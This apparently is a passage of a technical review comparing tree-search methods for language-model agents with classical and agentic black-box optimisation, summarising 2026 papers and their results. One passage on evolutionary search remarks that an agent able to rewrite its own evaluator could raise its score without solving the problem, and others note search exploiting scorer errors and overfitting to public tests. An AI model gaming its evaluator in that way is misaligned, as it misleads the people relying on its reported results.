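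Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TreeFlex* that all three use a fixed procedure to choose where to search next. The model only proposes continuations and scores them.

In the WebArena results listed in *PLAN-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), search didn't make up for a weaker harness. Koh and colleagues' search agent completed 19.2% of the tasks with GPT-4o, while an ordinary step-by-step agent from the BrowserGym toolkit completed 24.3% with the same model. AgentOccam, another step-by-step agent, completed 45.7% with the older GPT-4 Turbo, using a harness that removes irrelevant material from each page. These agents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of search, but the differences between harnesses were clearly large.

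### The argument against greedy choice

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for search. It treats the ordinary language-model agent as greedy, meaning that the agent always takes the action with the highest immediate score.

A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest score, can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose an agent is looking for the manual of a discontinued lamp, and the shop's home page has links called "Lamps" (scored 0.8) and "Archive" (scored 0.3). The lamps page lists only current products and leads to a reward of 0, while the archive has the manual and leads to a reward of M. Any reward comes one click later. The greedy agent picks "Lamps" and gets 0, however large M is. If the task is scored 1 or 0, the greedy agent always fails, while an agent that picks "Archive" would always succeed.

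Keeping more candidates doesn't solve this. Beam search extends several partial sequences at once and keeps those with the highest total scores. If it keeps eight and the home page has nine misleading links that all score higher than "Archive", it drops the right link after the first click. A search that keeps more sequences fails in the same way if the page has enough of these misleading links.

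Looking ahead solves this problem. An agent that simulates each click and the one after it finds a total reward of 0 for "Lamps" and M for "Archive". Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, although it counts the rewards of both clicks. Elsewhere in the paper, their formula for *k*-step lookahead adds up *k* rewards, which would make this two-step lookahead.

Longer lookahead has the same weakness further out. Wang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that looks *k* steps ahead in a task of H steps can miss at least

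R_max · ⌊(H − 1) / (*k* + 1)⌋

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that looks three steps ahead in a 21-step task can miss five such rewards, if each one lies just beyond what it simulates.

### The knowledge-graph experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the argument with questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which an agent might go from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Each question came with a piece of the graph that contained a route to the answer, so the agent could see where each link led and only had to choose which links to follow.

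The researchers compared four ways of choosing a link, testing each with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in two existing agent designs. The greedy agent took the best-scoring link, beam search kept eight partial routes, and the short lookahead added up the scores over two steps. Their method, FLARE, used MCTS with 16 simulations of up to three steps for each decision. The first three columns give the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions, averaged over models and designs. The last column gives how often the agent's first move was a trap, a link that looked best at first but led to a bad part of the graph.

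| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | First move into a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6% |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9% |
| Short lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 17.8% |

Beam search went into the traps even more often than the greedy agent, though it answered slightly more questions correctly. After a first mistake, the greedy agent still reached the answer 5.4% of the time, compared with 29.7% for FLARE, which looks ahead. When the researchers forced a correct first move, all the methods they compared did about equally well, so most of the difference came from the first move.

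In the same design, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat greedy GPT-4o in five of six comparisons and lost the sixth by 0.1 points. This is a striking result for a small model, but search uses far more computation per decision, and all four models date from 2024.

FLARE also changes the scorer, using a language model to compare whole simulated routes instead of adding up scores for single steps. The short lookahead is the fairer test of looking ahead because it uses the same step scores as the greedy agent, and it accounts for roughly half of FLARE's gain. The rest could come from deeper search, the better scorer or the extra computation.

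### What the argument assumes

Greedy choice fails in these proofs because the score is bad. Let Q*(*h*, *a*) be the chance of success if the agent takes action *a* after history *h* and then acts as well as possible. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q* is optimal, even though it chooses one action at a time and never simulates anything. In the lamp example, "Archive" has a true value of M and "Lamps" has a true value of 0, so a greedy agent with correct values would click on "Archive".

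Wang and colleagues say they don't assume the score reflects future rewards, so their proofs show that local scores can mislead, not that choosing step by step is a mistake. FLARE itself chooses step by step. After each search, it takes the action with the highest estimated value, observes the new state and searches again. It differs from the greedy agent in how much computation it uses to estimate an action's value.

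The quality of a language model's own estimate depends partly on training. Reinforcement learning credits actions for the final outcome, so the model learns something about their later consequences. Wang and colleagues' results on ALFWorld's household tasks fit this. A ReAct agent with GPT-4o mini completed 61.3% of the tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without any tree search. With 200 test tasks, the last two results differ by less than one task.

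An agent can also look ahead in its reasoning. Before renaming a label, it might write that other programs could depend on the old name and decide to search for them first. It is then predicting the next state without a separate program to build a tree. Wang and colleagues list the trained agent that thinks before acting as having partial lookahead, so the line between reasoning and planning is less sharp than their argument suggests.

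*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a step-by-step policy can learn to search. The agent explores a hidden tree with the goal at the end of one branch. At each point it learns only where it is and whether this is a junction, a dead end or the goal. It can go down a branch or back up, and is rewarded only at the goal. A small transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use, can solve this task with two attention heads (parts that look up information in the history). One tracks which branches the agent has tried, and the other detects dead ends and sends the agent back.

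Yang and colleagues proved that a transformer can learn depth-first search through reinforcement learning, without any demonstrations. The agent picks one action at a time and uses its history to remember what it has tried. After training on trees one level deep and then two levels deep, it could also search deeper trees. However, their model is much simpler than a real language model, and its agent can always go back up the tree.

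The remaining assumption is that the agent knows where each action leads. It can look this up in the knowledge graph, but on a website it has to try the action or predict the result.

### Trying actions for real

Some actions can't be part of a search. If an agent clicked "Place order" in three versions of a checkout to find the cheapest, it would place three orders.

Even when actions are harmless, exploring them takes a lot of repetition if the agent can only go back by starting again. In the tree with three choices at each of five steps, reaching all 243 end points this way takes 243 × 5 = 1,215 real actions. Replaying actions also works only if the site hasn't changed in the meantime, and on a live shop another customer may have bought the last lamp.

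Search is easier in software tasks because the harness can save a copy of the project at every step. SWE-Search, an earlier agent for repairing code, keeps these copies in a tree and runs MCTS over them. But restoring a copy doesn't undo an email the program has sent or a change it has made in an outside database.

Search also depends on its scorer, and more search gives the scorer more chances to be wrong. If the scorer wrongly approves 2% of bad states, an agent that checks five bad states has about a 10% chance of encountering an error, while a search through 363 bad states will encounter about seven. Search is designed to pursue states with high scores, including those the scorer wrongly approved.

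Wei and colleagues report this problem in practice. Search works best when there is a reliable check, such as unit tests for code or numerical answers in mathematics. In these areas, the gains reported for MCTS methods are routinely 10% to 40% over a single attempt. When the scores guiding the search have little to do with correctness, more search can make the results worse. Search also helps little on easy tasks, and it can't get very deep when checking takes most of the computation. Wei and colleagues suggest simpler methods in these cases, such as making a few attempts and ranking them.

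### Predicting the next page

A world model predicts what an action will do, so an agent can explore possible actions without taking them on the real site. Xiao and colleagues tested whether WebWorld, their simulator of websites, could be used this way in addition to supplying training data. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, the simulator predicted the page each would lead to, and a language model scored the predictions. The agent then took the action whose prediction scored best.

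The test used MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks. GPT-4o scored 64.3 when it acted directly. The searches in this table considered three actions at a time:

| Predicts the pages | Scores them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, one page at a time | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o, comparing pairs | 64.5 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o, one page at a time | 64.8 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o, comparing pairs | 65.5 |
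| WebWorld | GPT-5, comparing pairs | 67.5 |

The standard error for GPT-4o on these tasks is about 1.9 points, so most of the differences could be noise. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the scorer added 2 points, more than any change of simulator did. MCTS scored 65.4 with WebWorld and GPT-4o, no better than picking the best of three.

Xiao and colleagues call the gains bounded and conclude that the simulator is more useful for training than for search. On the same kind of tasks, training on simulated pages raised the small model Qwen3-8B from 49.4% to 59.3%. One reason for the limited gains from search may be that WebWorld's predictions are too optimistic. It tends to show the outcome that the agent's action was meant to produce. If the agent clicks "Add to basket" for a lamp that is out of stock, the predicted page may show the lamp in the basket, and a scorer that sees only this page cannot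 detect the error.

A better simulator may not be enough. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact simulator by copying the environment and running the proposed action in the copy. The agents could either simulate an action or take it. They played two puzzle games, FrozenLake and Sokoban, found their way around a simulated home and controlled a robot arm.

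Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator available: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed the same. GPT-5 rose from 47% to 48% and GPT-5 mini from 41% to 43%. Llama 4 Maverick simulated at least one action in over 99% of its tasks and fell from 35% to 27%. Results were even worse when all the agents had to simulate before acting.

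The agents often repeated the same simulations or kept changing their plans without making progress. They also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it instead of comparing several. Part of the loss may come from the published procedure, in which a simulated action uses up a step just like a real one. A more capable model can benefit from simulation on a suitable task. GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on FrozenLake, where a wrong move drops the player through the ice.

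This experiment tests whether an agent can decide when to simulate and how to use the result. The results show that adding a simulator to an agent's tools is not enough. They don't count against conventional tree search, in which the harness handles both.

### Searching over plans instead of clicks

Most possible clicks on a page are irrelevant to the task, so a search over individual clicks wastes much of its budget. Zhang and colleagues instead search over short subplans, such as "filter the results by price". A planner proposes up to three subplans, the UCT rule picks one, and a second part of the agent carries it out with as many clicks and keystrokes as needed. This makes the search tree much shallower.

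The score for a subplan is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 if the agent completed the subplan and 0 if it didn't. The second, between 0 and 1, estimates progress towards the overall goal. A failed subplan therefore scores zero, however promising it sounded. When the researchers removed the completion check, the search used nearly twice as much of its budget, largely on branches where the agent hadn't completed the subplan. If a subplan fails, the model can rewrite it instead of abandoning the branch.

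Zhang and colleagues compared searches over clicks and over subplans in the same WebArena set-up:

| Search method | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search over clicks | 29.3% | 45.5% |
| MCTS over clicks | 29.3% | 45.8% |
| Simple search over subplans | 34.8% | 50.0% |
| MCTS over subplans (Plan-MCTS) | 38.8% | 55.3% |

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) made almost no difference when it searched over clicks, but it added 4 to 5 points when it searched over subplans. The subplan version, Plan-MCTS, also needed 28% fewer actions than MCTS over clicks. This is good evidence that what an agent searches over matters more than which search method it uses.

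The Plan-MCTS comparison doesn't show that search is better than no search, because it includes no agent that acts without searching. Results from other papers offer only a rough substitute. With GPT-4o, Plan-MCTS completed 39.2% of the WebArena tasks, more than the other GPT-4o agents listed. AgentOccam, which doesn't search, completed 45.7%. Part of Plan-MCTS's benefit may also come from shorter contexts. It replaces the record of clicks from earlier subplans with a list of those subplans, and restoring the full record made the agent about 10% worse at completing each subplan.

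### Letting the model decide where to search

UCT reduces each branch to an average score and a visit count, which leaves out what the agent learned there. *TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a method for web research, replaces these numbers with a model's judgement. The agent can continue a branch, try a new one or go back, and the model rates the value, uncertainty and risk of each option as low, medium or high. The harness converts the ratings to 0, 1 or 2 and picks the option with the highest value plus uncertainty minus risk.

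TreeFlex, which Li and colleagues at Meta introduced in October 2026, also drops the formula. It uses the same language model in two roles. In the Reflection role, the model reads the task and a short summary of every saved state, picks a state to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. In the Execution role, it carries out the instruction with the usual tools, then saves a new state or proposes a solution. Reflection either accepts the solution or continues the search from another state.

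The harness restores the chosen state before Execution begins. For software, it restores a copy of the project and the history of that branch. For research on a fixed set of documents, summaries of the earlier work are enough, because reading a document doesn't change it. The harness keeps material from other branches out of the context, so a failed attempt doesn't take up space when the agent tries something else.

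Li and colleagues tested research agents on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require evidence from several documents in a fixed collection. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in three designs on the same 616 questions. The linear agent keeps one growing history, as in ReAct. FoldAgent does subtasks in temporary side branches and brings back only a report, so it can't reopen a branch later. TreeFlex can choose a state to resume. All three had a context limit of 32,768 tokens, not counting the initial prompt. FoldAgent could open ten branches, and TreeFlex could resume ten times.

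On 150 test questions with eight attempts each, TreeFlex answered 48.8% correctly, compared with 42.8% for FoldAgent and 41.5% for the linear agent. Raising the linear agent's context limit to 254,000 tokens only brought it to 42.7%, so a larger context wasn't enough to match TreeFlex. TreeFlex improved most over the linear agent on questions of medium difficulty, where it answered 42.0% correctly and the linear agent 28.5%. On the hardest questions, TreeFlex answered 13.4% correctly and the linear agent 3.9%.

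TreeFlex also averaged 30.4 searches and page reads per attempt, compared with 5.4 for the linear agent. To compare them at a similar number of searches and reads, Li and colleagues ran the linear agent five times, using 27 in total, and chose the answer by vote. This scored 44.0%, which left about two thirds of TreeFlex's lead.

For software, they used Qwen3.5-9B and all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts at each. The context limit was the same. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after reinforcement learning:

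| System | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FoldAgent, original prompt | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| FoldAgent, prompt for small subtasks | 49.5% | 45.2% |
| TreeFlex | 51.1% | 54.9% |

Search explains only part of the gap between 54.9% and 43.3% in the headline result. With its original prompt, the untrained FoldAgent opened a side branch in only 2 of 1,500 attempts and hit the context limit in 96% of them. With a prompt to split the repair into small subtasks, it came within 1.6 points of TreeFlex. Training then made this version worse, apparently because the agent earned a reward only if it formally ended its run, while the final test counted any working repair.

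FoldAgent also trained on the 217 tasks that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed, while TreeFlex trained on the 250 tasks where either system had mixed results. TreeFlex took 29.3 minutes per task after training, compared with 6.4 for FoldAgent with its original prompt. Li and colleagues didn't run a linear agent on these tasks, and they trained each system only once. Both systems also perform far worse than larger models such as Claude Opus 4.5 in a plain loop, and nobody has shown that such models would gain as much from TreeFlex.

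It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from exploring alternatives. As training raised TreeFlex's score on the software tasks from 51.1% to 54.9%, the share of attempts that went back to an earlier state fell from 43.0% to 12.2%. In the research tasks, versions of TreeFlex that branched much more often weren't consistently more accurate. The gain may come as much from working in short, clean contexts and checking proposed solutions as from exploring alternatives.

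## How do agents compare with optimisation algorithms when the goal is a score?

Tree search over actions looks for a route to a goal. In other tasks, a test scores each candidate solution, and the problem is choosing which candidate to try next. Suppose the shop's owner wants the order database to answer queries faster. The database has a dozen settings, such as how much memory to reserve and how many connections to allow. No formula gives the speed for a combination of settings, so the owner has to run a speed test, which takes ten minutes each time.

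Researchers call this black-box optimisation. In the notation of Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, the aim is to find

*x*\* ∈ argmaxₓ *f*(*x*)

where *x* is a candidate and *f*(*x*) is its score. After *t* − 1 tests, the optimiser has the history (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ₋₁) and uses it to pick *x*ₜ. This continues until a budget of B tests runs out.

Optimisation algorithms are older than language models and still hard to beat at tuning a fixed list of numbers. Language models that propose one candidate per call have mostly done about as well as these algorithms or worse. Full agents, which can run code and study earlier results before each test, now do better than the algorithms in several areas, though their lead depends heavily on which model they use. The set of possible candidates often matters more than the method used to search it.

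### The classical methods

Random search draws every candidate at random from the allowed ranges. It doesn't use the results of earlier tests, so it is a useful baseline for other methods to beat.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) splits past tests into a good group and the rest. It estimates how densely each group covers each part of the range, and picks a candidate for which

*l*(*x*) / *g*(*x*)

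is high, where *l* is the density of the good group and *g* the density of the rest. If the fast runs mostly reserved 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory and the slow ones were spread evenly, TPE will test more values between 4 and 8.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud:

*x* ~ N(μ, σ²C)

Here μ is the centre of the cloud, σ its overall width and C its shape. After each batch, the algorithm moves the centre towards the best candidates and stretches the cloud in the directions that led to improvement. If more memory helps only when there are also more connections, C comes to reflect this and the algorithm tends to raise both together.

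Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process (GP), to the results of past tests. The model predicts an untested candidate's score and how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm then tests a candidate that has a high predicted score or whose result would greatly improve the model. TuRBO, a well-known version, searches a small region that it expands when scores are improving and shrinks when they aren't.

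None of these algorithms uses the meaning of a setting. The memory limit is just one number among twelve.

### Searching over programs

In evolutionary program search, each candidate is a whole program. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, stores programs with their scores. A language model receives some of the better ones and writes a new version, an evaluator runs it, and the harness stores it if it is good enough. AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can change larger programs and has improved several mathematical bounds. ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve are similar open-source systems.

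In these systems the harness chooses which old programs to put in the prompt, and the model usually gives a single response without using tools. A full agent decides what to do between tests, and might read the code, try something on a small sample or even run TPE.

A system that can rewrite code can also change the space it is searching. If the shop's slow query reads through every order, adding an index may help far more than any combination of the twelve settings. TPE can't propose an index unless someone has included it as an option. But a larger space also contains many more candidates that crash.

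### The autoresearch comparison

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model to make it predict text better. That month, *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on the same task. The researchers ran each method with three random seeds and gave each run 24 hours of training time on one GPU. Each trial trained a model of about 50 million parameters for five minutes.

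Most of the methods could change only 14 settings, such as the model's depth and its learning rates. The code-editing agent could rewrite the training script. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs per byte of unseen text, so lower is better. All methods started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991. These are the main results, with the spread between seeds:

| Method | Bits per byte | Trials that ran out of memory |
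|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.9766 ± 0.0008 | 13% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

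TPE and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 are effectively tied, since the difference of 0.0002 is far smaller than the spread between seeds. The worst method in the table was a language model that picked values for the 14 settings directly. Its runs rarely ran out of memory, but it made tiny changes and barely improved on the starting point.

Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. On 30% of the trials, the model receives the candidate that CMA-ES proposes, along with the CMA-ES mean (μ), step size (σ) and covariance matrix (C), the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The model can replace the candidate, and it nearly always did. CMA-ES is updated with the result either way. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and switched to a form of attention that uses less memory.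 That trial achieved the best score of the run up to that point.

The evidence for Centaur is promising but limited. With Opus 4.6, its lead over TPE is roughly twice the standard error, based on three runs of each method on one task. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the language model proposed 32% of the trials but only 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more productive than those of CMA-ES. Giving the model more control also did harm, and when Qwen3.5-27B proposed 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone. With the 0.8-billion-parameter model proposing only 10%, Centaur reached 0.9744 in two runs, about as good as the version with Opus.

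The 24 hours exclude the time the language models spent writing proposals, so the comparison doesn't show which method is fastest or cheapest overall. Stronger models have also come out since. More importantly, the "agent" in this study had no tools. It received the current script and a list of past results, and returned a whole new script in one completion. It couldn't test an idea on a small scale or look anything up.

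Other tuning studies also suggest caution about language models that only give advice. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) traces a language-model adviser's early lead on tabular data to the sensible default configuration it started from. When classical search started from the same configuration, it caught up within a few tests and then overtook the adviser. The model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points during tuning and nothing measurable on held-out data, which the search never used. Ferreira and colleagues avoided this unequal comparison by giving every method the same start.

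With very few tests, the classical methods may not differ much. In *AgentHPOBench* (2026), random search averaged 0.325 and TPE 0.298, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two small open-weight models did worse. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B scored 0.112 and Gemma2-2B scored 0.089.

### Simple sampling against evolutionary search

A complicated evolutionary system may be no better than asking the same model for many programs and keeping the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (February 2026), using nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

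Independent sampling generates every program from the same prompt. Sequential sampling generates and runs a batch of programs, then includes a random selection of the working ones in the prompt for the next batch. Scores don't affect this selection, so sequential sampling selects for quality only at the end, when it keeps the best program overall.

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost, so any single win could be luck, but nothing in the results suggests that its added complexity helped. On ten programming-contest problems, where each method wrote 50 programs, both simple sampling methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

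AlphaEvolve remained well ahead on one problem. It found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from better search.

Reformulating one of the nine problems improved the result more than changing the search method did. The problem asks for the lowest possible bound in an inequality about functions and their Fourier transforms. The earlier record was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to make it easier to optimise and cover a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. This further improvement of 0.0039 was about twenty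 times the original gain of 0.0002.

This supports the idea that agents benefit from being able to change the search space, but here people changed it. The evaluator determined which functions counted, and none of the search systems could alter it. Letting an agent rewrite its own evaluator would be risky, because the agent could raise its score without solving the problem.

Differences in prompts can also make one algorithm look better than another. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints, such as placing circles of different sizes at the corners and edges. ShinkaEvolve found its best published result in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plain description. If only one system in a comparison gets such hints, the comparison mainly measures the effect of the hints.

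Gideoni and colleagues also compared the sampling methods with AIDE on ten competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark of past contests on the data-science site Kaggle. AIDE was designed for such contests and searches a tree of solution scripts. Each method had 24 hours per competition. Sequential sampling did better than AIDE in six of the ten competitions, and independent sampling did better than AIDE in two. AIDE and sequential sampling each reached medal level in five competitions, but all five of sequential sampling's results were silver or better, compared with three of AIDE's. In these competitions, building on earlier programs helped, but AIDE's more elaborate search didn't add much.

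### What evolutionary runs change

A rising score doesn't show whether the search has found a new algorithm or merely adjusted some numbers. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (May 2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues released EvoTrace, a collection of 121 complete runs of 100 rounds each, with more than 10,000 programs. The runs cover ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and two similar systems, with five language models, on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems.

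A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels agreed well with a human check. Adjusting numerical constants was the most common type, but other edits were more likely to help. The odds of a better score were 3.6 times as high for edits that added an outside software library, 1.6 times for edits that made the program more efficient and 1.55 times for changes to its structure. The library figure is the least certain because it comes from only 104 edits and that type's label was the one that proved unreliable in the human check.

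The searches also repeated themselves. About 30% of the lines of code they added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. Some of these may be routine lines that many programs need. But the share of repeated lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs, which suggests that the model often returned to ideas the search had already dropped.

Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program's structure and its constants separately, to distinguish new structure from adjusted numbers. They took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on mathematical problems, kept the structure fixed and tuned the constants using Bayesian optimisation with only 24 tests. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the best score from the full run. In one geometry problem, the run had finished at 0.521, and tuning a program from the middle of it gave 0.886.

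In practice, the language model should change the structure and an optimiser should set the numbers. Centaur comes close to this, but its language model can't change the structure.

High scores in these runs also did not always carry over to new tests. In the programming contests, the search used public tests, while the official ranking uses private ones. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose but it lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, where OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

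Part of this problem is statistical. Suppose 50 candidates are equally good and each test has a random error of 3 percentage points. The top score will, on average, be almost 7 points too high, because the search has picked the luckiest candidate. Gideoni and colleagues found this effect in search systems that designed small programs to answer competition mathematics questions by calling a model several times. The winning designs scored lower when retested, and a simple majority vote over the model's answers did better on new questions. They recommend a small first test for every candidate and a larger second test for the most promising ones.

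### How quickly does the score improve?

The final score hides how much of the budget a search needed to get there. This matters when each test is a laboratory experiment that costs thousands of dollars. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, published in July 2026, therefore measure the whole run. If *r*ᵢ is the score of candidate *i*, the best score after *n* tests is

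R(*n*) = max of *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ

and the efficiency of a run with N tests is the average of this best-so-far score:

R̄ = (1/N) · Σₙ R(*n*)

For example, two runs of five tests may both peak at 0.6:

| Best score after test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early success | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Late success | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.26 |

The two runs have the same final score, but one is twice as good as the other by average best-so-far score. The owner could have stopped the better run after two tests. The average depends on the number of tests. If both runs continued to 100 tests without improving, their averages would be about 0.60 and 0.58.

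Yang and Cao used this measure to compare four search structures on twelve programming tasks, such as making a ray tracer or a text-matching program run faster. Qwen3-Coder-480B proposed each edit in a single completion, and each structure had 500 tests and three seeds. Greedy search improved 64 programs separately, always keeping the better version of each. Beam search kept up to 64 programs after each round. The other two structures were Monte Carlo tree search and an evolutionary method.

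No search structure was best on every task. Beam search often improved fastest at the start, for instance on blurring an image. The evolutionary method did best on tasks where many edits crashed, including the ray tracer, because it kept a varied population and so had other programs to work from. On an encryption task, greedy search had the best final score but beam search was more efficient. These results depend partly on the set-up. Greedy search spread 500 tests over 64 programs, so it could make only about eight edits to each, and it might have done better with fewer programs.

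Since nobody knows the best structure for a task beforehand, Yang and Cao built an adaptive policy called fluid. It runs up to 64 chains of edits and gives the next test to the free chain with the highest value of

U = ρ + *q* + ½ · √(ln(*n* + 1) / (*n*ₖ + 1))

Here ρ is the fraction of the chain's last five tests that improved it, and *q* is the chain's best score relative to the run's best. *n* is the number of tests so far, and *n*ₖ is the number this chain has had. The square root favours chains with few tests, as in the UCT rule for tree search.

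Suppose there have been 100 tests on three chains:

| Chain | ρ | *q* | Tests | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the best program but has stopped improving | 0 | 1.0 | 60 | 1.14 |
| Close behind and still improving | 0.4 | 0.8 | 30 | 1.39 |
| New and still weak | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.02 |

Fluid gives the next test to the chain that is close behind and still improving. It also restarts stuck chains, sometimes from a good program that another chain found.

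Fluid's efficiency, scaled by the best score seen on each task and averaged over the twelve tasks, was 0.780, compared with 0.718 for beam search, the best fixed structure. Picking the most efficient fixed structure for each task with hindsight would have given 0.784. Fluid's result is strong, but Yang and Cao designed it after studying the fixed structures on these same twelve tasks, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

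### Full agents on numerical problems

These studies don't settle whether an agent with tools can beat an optimisation algorithm, because their models mostly wrote one completion per proposal. Chen and colleagues tested full agents in October 2026. Their main agent was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the Codex harness. The agent could write and run Python between tests, and it kept its files throughout the run. They also tested the same model without tools, using one completion per proposal.

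Scores in this benchmark are 70% the average best-so-far quality and 30% the final quality, so they reward early progress. All methods had the same starting data and the same number of tests:

| Method | Test functions | Model settings | Database settings | Chip layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.661 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.544 |
| Same model, one completion per proposal | 0.460 | 0.519 | 0.388 | 0.465 |
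| TuRBO | 0.592 | 0.387 | 0.660 | 0.438 |
| Bayesian optimisation with a GP | 0.497 | 0.432 | 0.531 | 0.527 |
| CMA-ES | 0.484 | 0.361 | 0.499 | 0.311 |
| TPE | 0.481 | 0.344 | 0.458 | 0.339 |
| Random search | 0.216 | 0.273 | 0.219 | 0.106 |

In a fifth area, molecular design, the agent scored 0.840 and the specialised optimisers did very badly. The agent therefore led in four of the five areas, and TuRBO led in the other, database tuning. The full agent also beat its single-completion version in every area, which suggests that studies that test agents without tools underestimate what agents can do. However, the agent's reasoning and code didn't count towards the budget. Leaving these out is reasonable if each test is an expensive experiment, but for the shop's ten-minute speed test, TuRBO would be better and cheaper.

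Much of the agent's strength comes from knowing what the settings mean. On six realistic tasks, it averaged 0.595 when it could see the names of the task and its settings, and 0.465 when the researchers hid them. Adding expert advice to the names lowered the average slightly, to 0.569. On artificial problems, correct advice about which settings mattered and how they mattered helped a lot, but almost all of that benefit disappeared when the advice named the wrong settings.

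The agent also made its own tools. In a chip-layout task, it fitted a simple linear model to the layouts it had already tested, used the model to construct a new layout, and raised the best score from 0.551 to 0.676 over the following rounds. Giving it a ready-made Bayesian optimiser did not help. Its average score over eight tasks was 0.589 without the optimiser, 0.574 when it could ask the optimiser for suggestions and 0.538 when it had the full set of controls.

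In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) are more positive about such tools. Their agent, Sara, runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and controls a Bayesian optimiser. It can accept or change the optimiser's suggestions, narrow the search region or redefine the goal halfway through. On test functions given without any description, Sara did about as well as Ax, a standard Bayesian optimisation package, while Centaur and another language-model method did much worse, sometimes worse than random search. Centaur had done best in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, but there its model had information about the task, which was tuning a language model.

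On problems with several goals, Sara's advantage over a version without the optimiser grew with the number of settings. An optimiser may therefore be most useful to an agent when there are many settings and the agent can't tell from their names what they do. When tuning neural networks with a description of the task, Sara improved faster than Ax at first, but they finished at about the same level.

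Brunzema and colleagues also had to disguise the test functions, because the functions' best points are in textbooks and Sara solved some of the undisguised ones on the first attempt.

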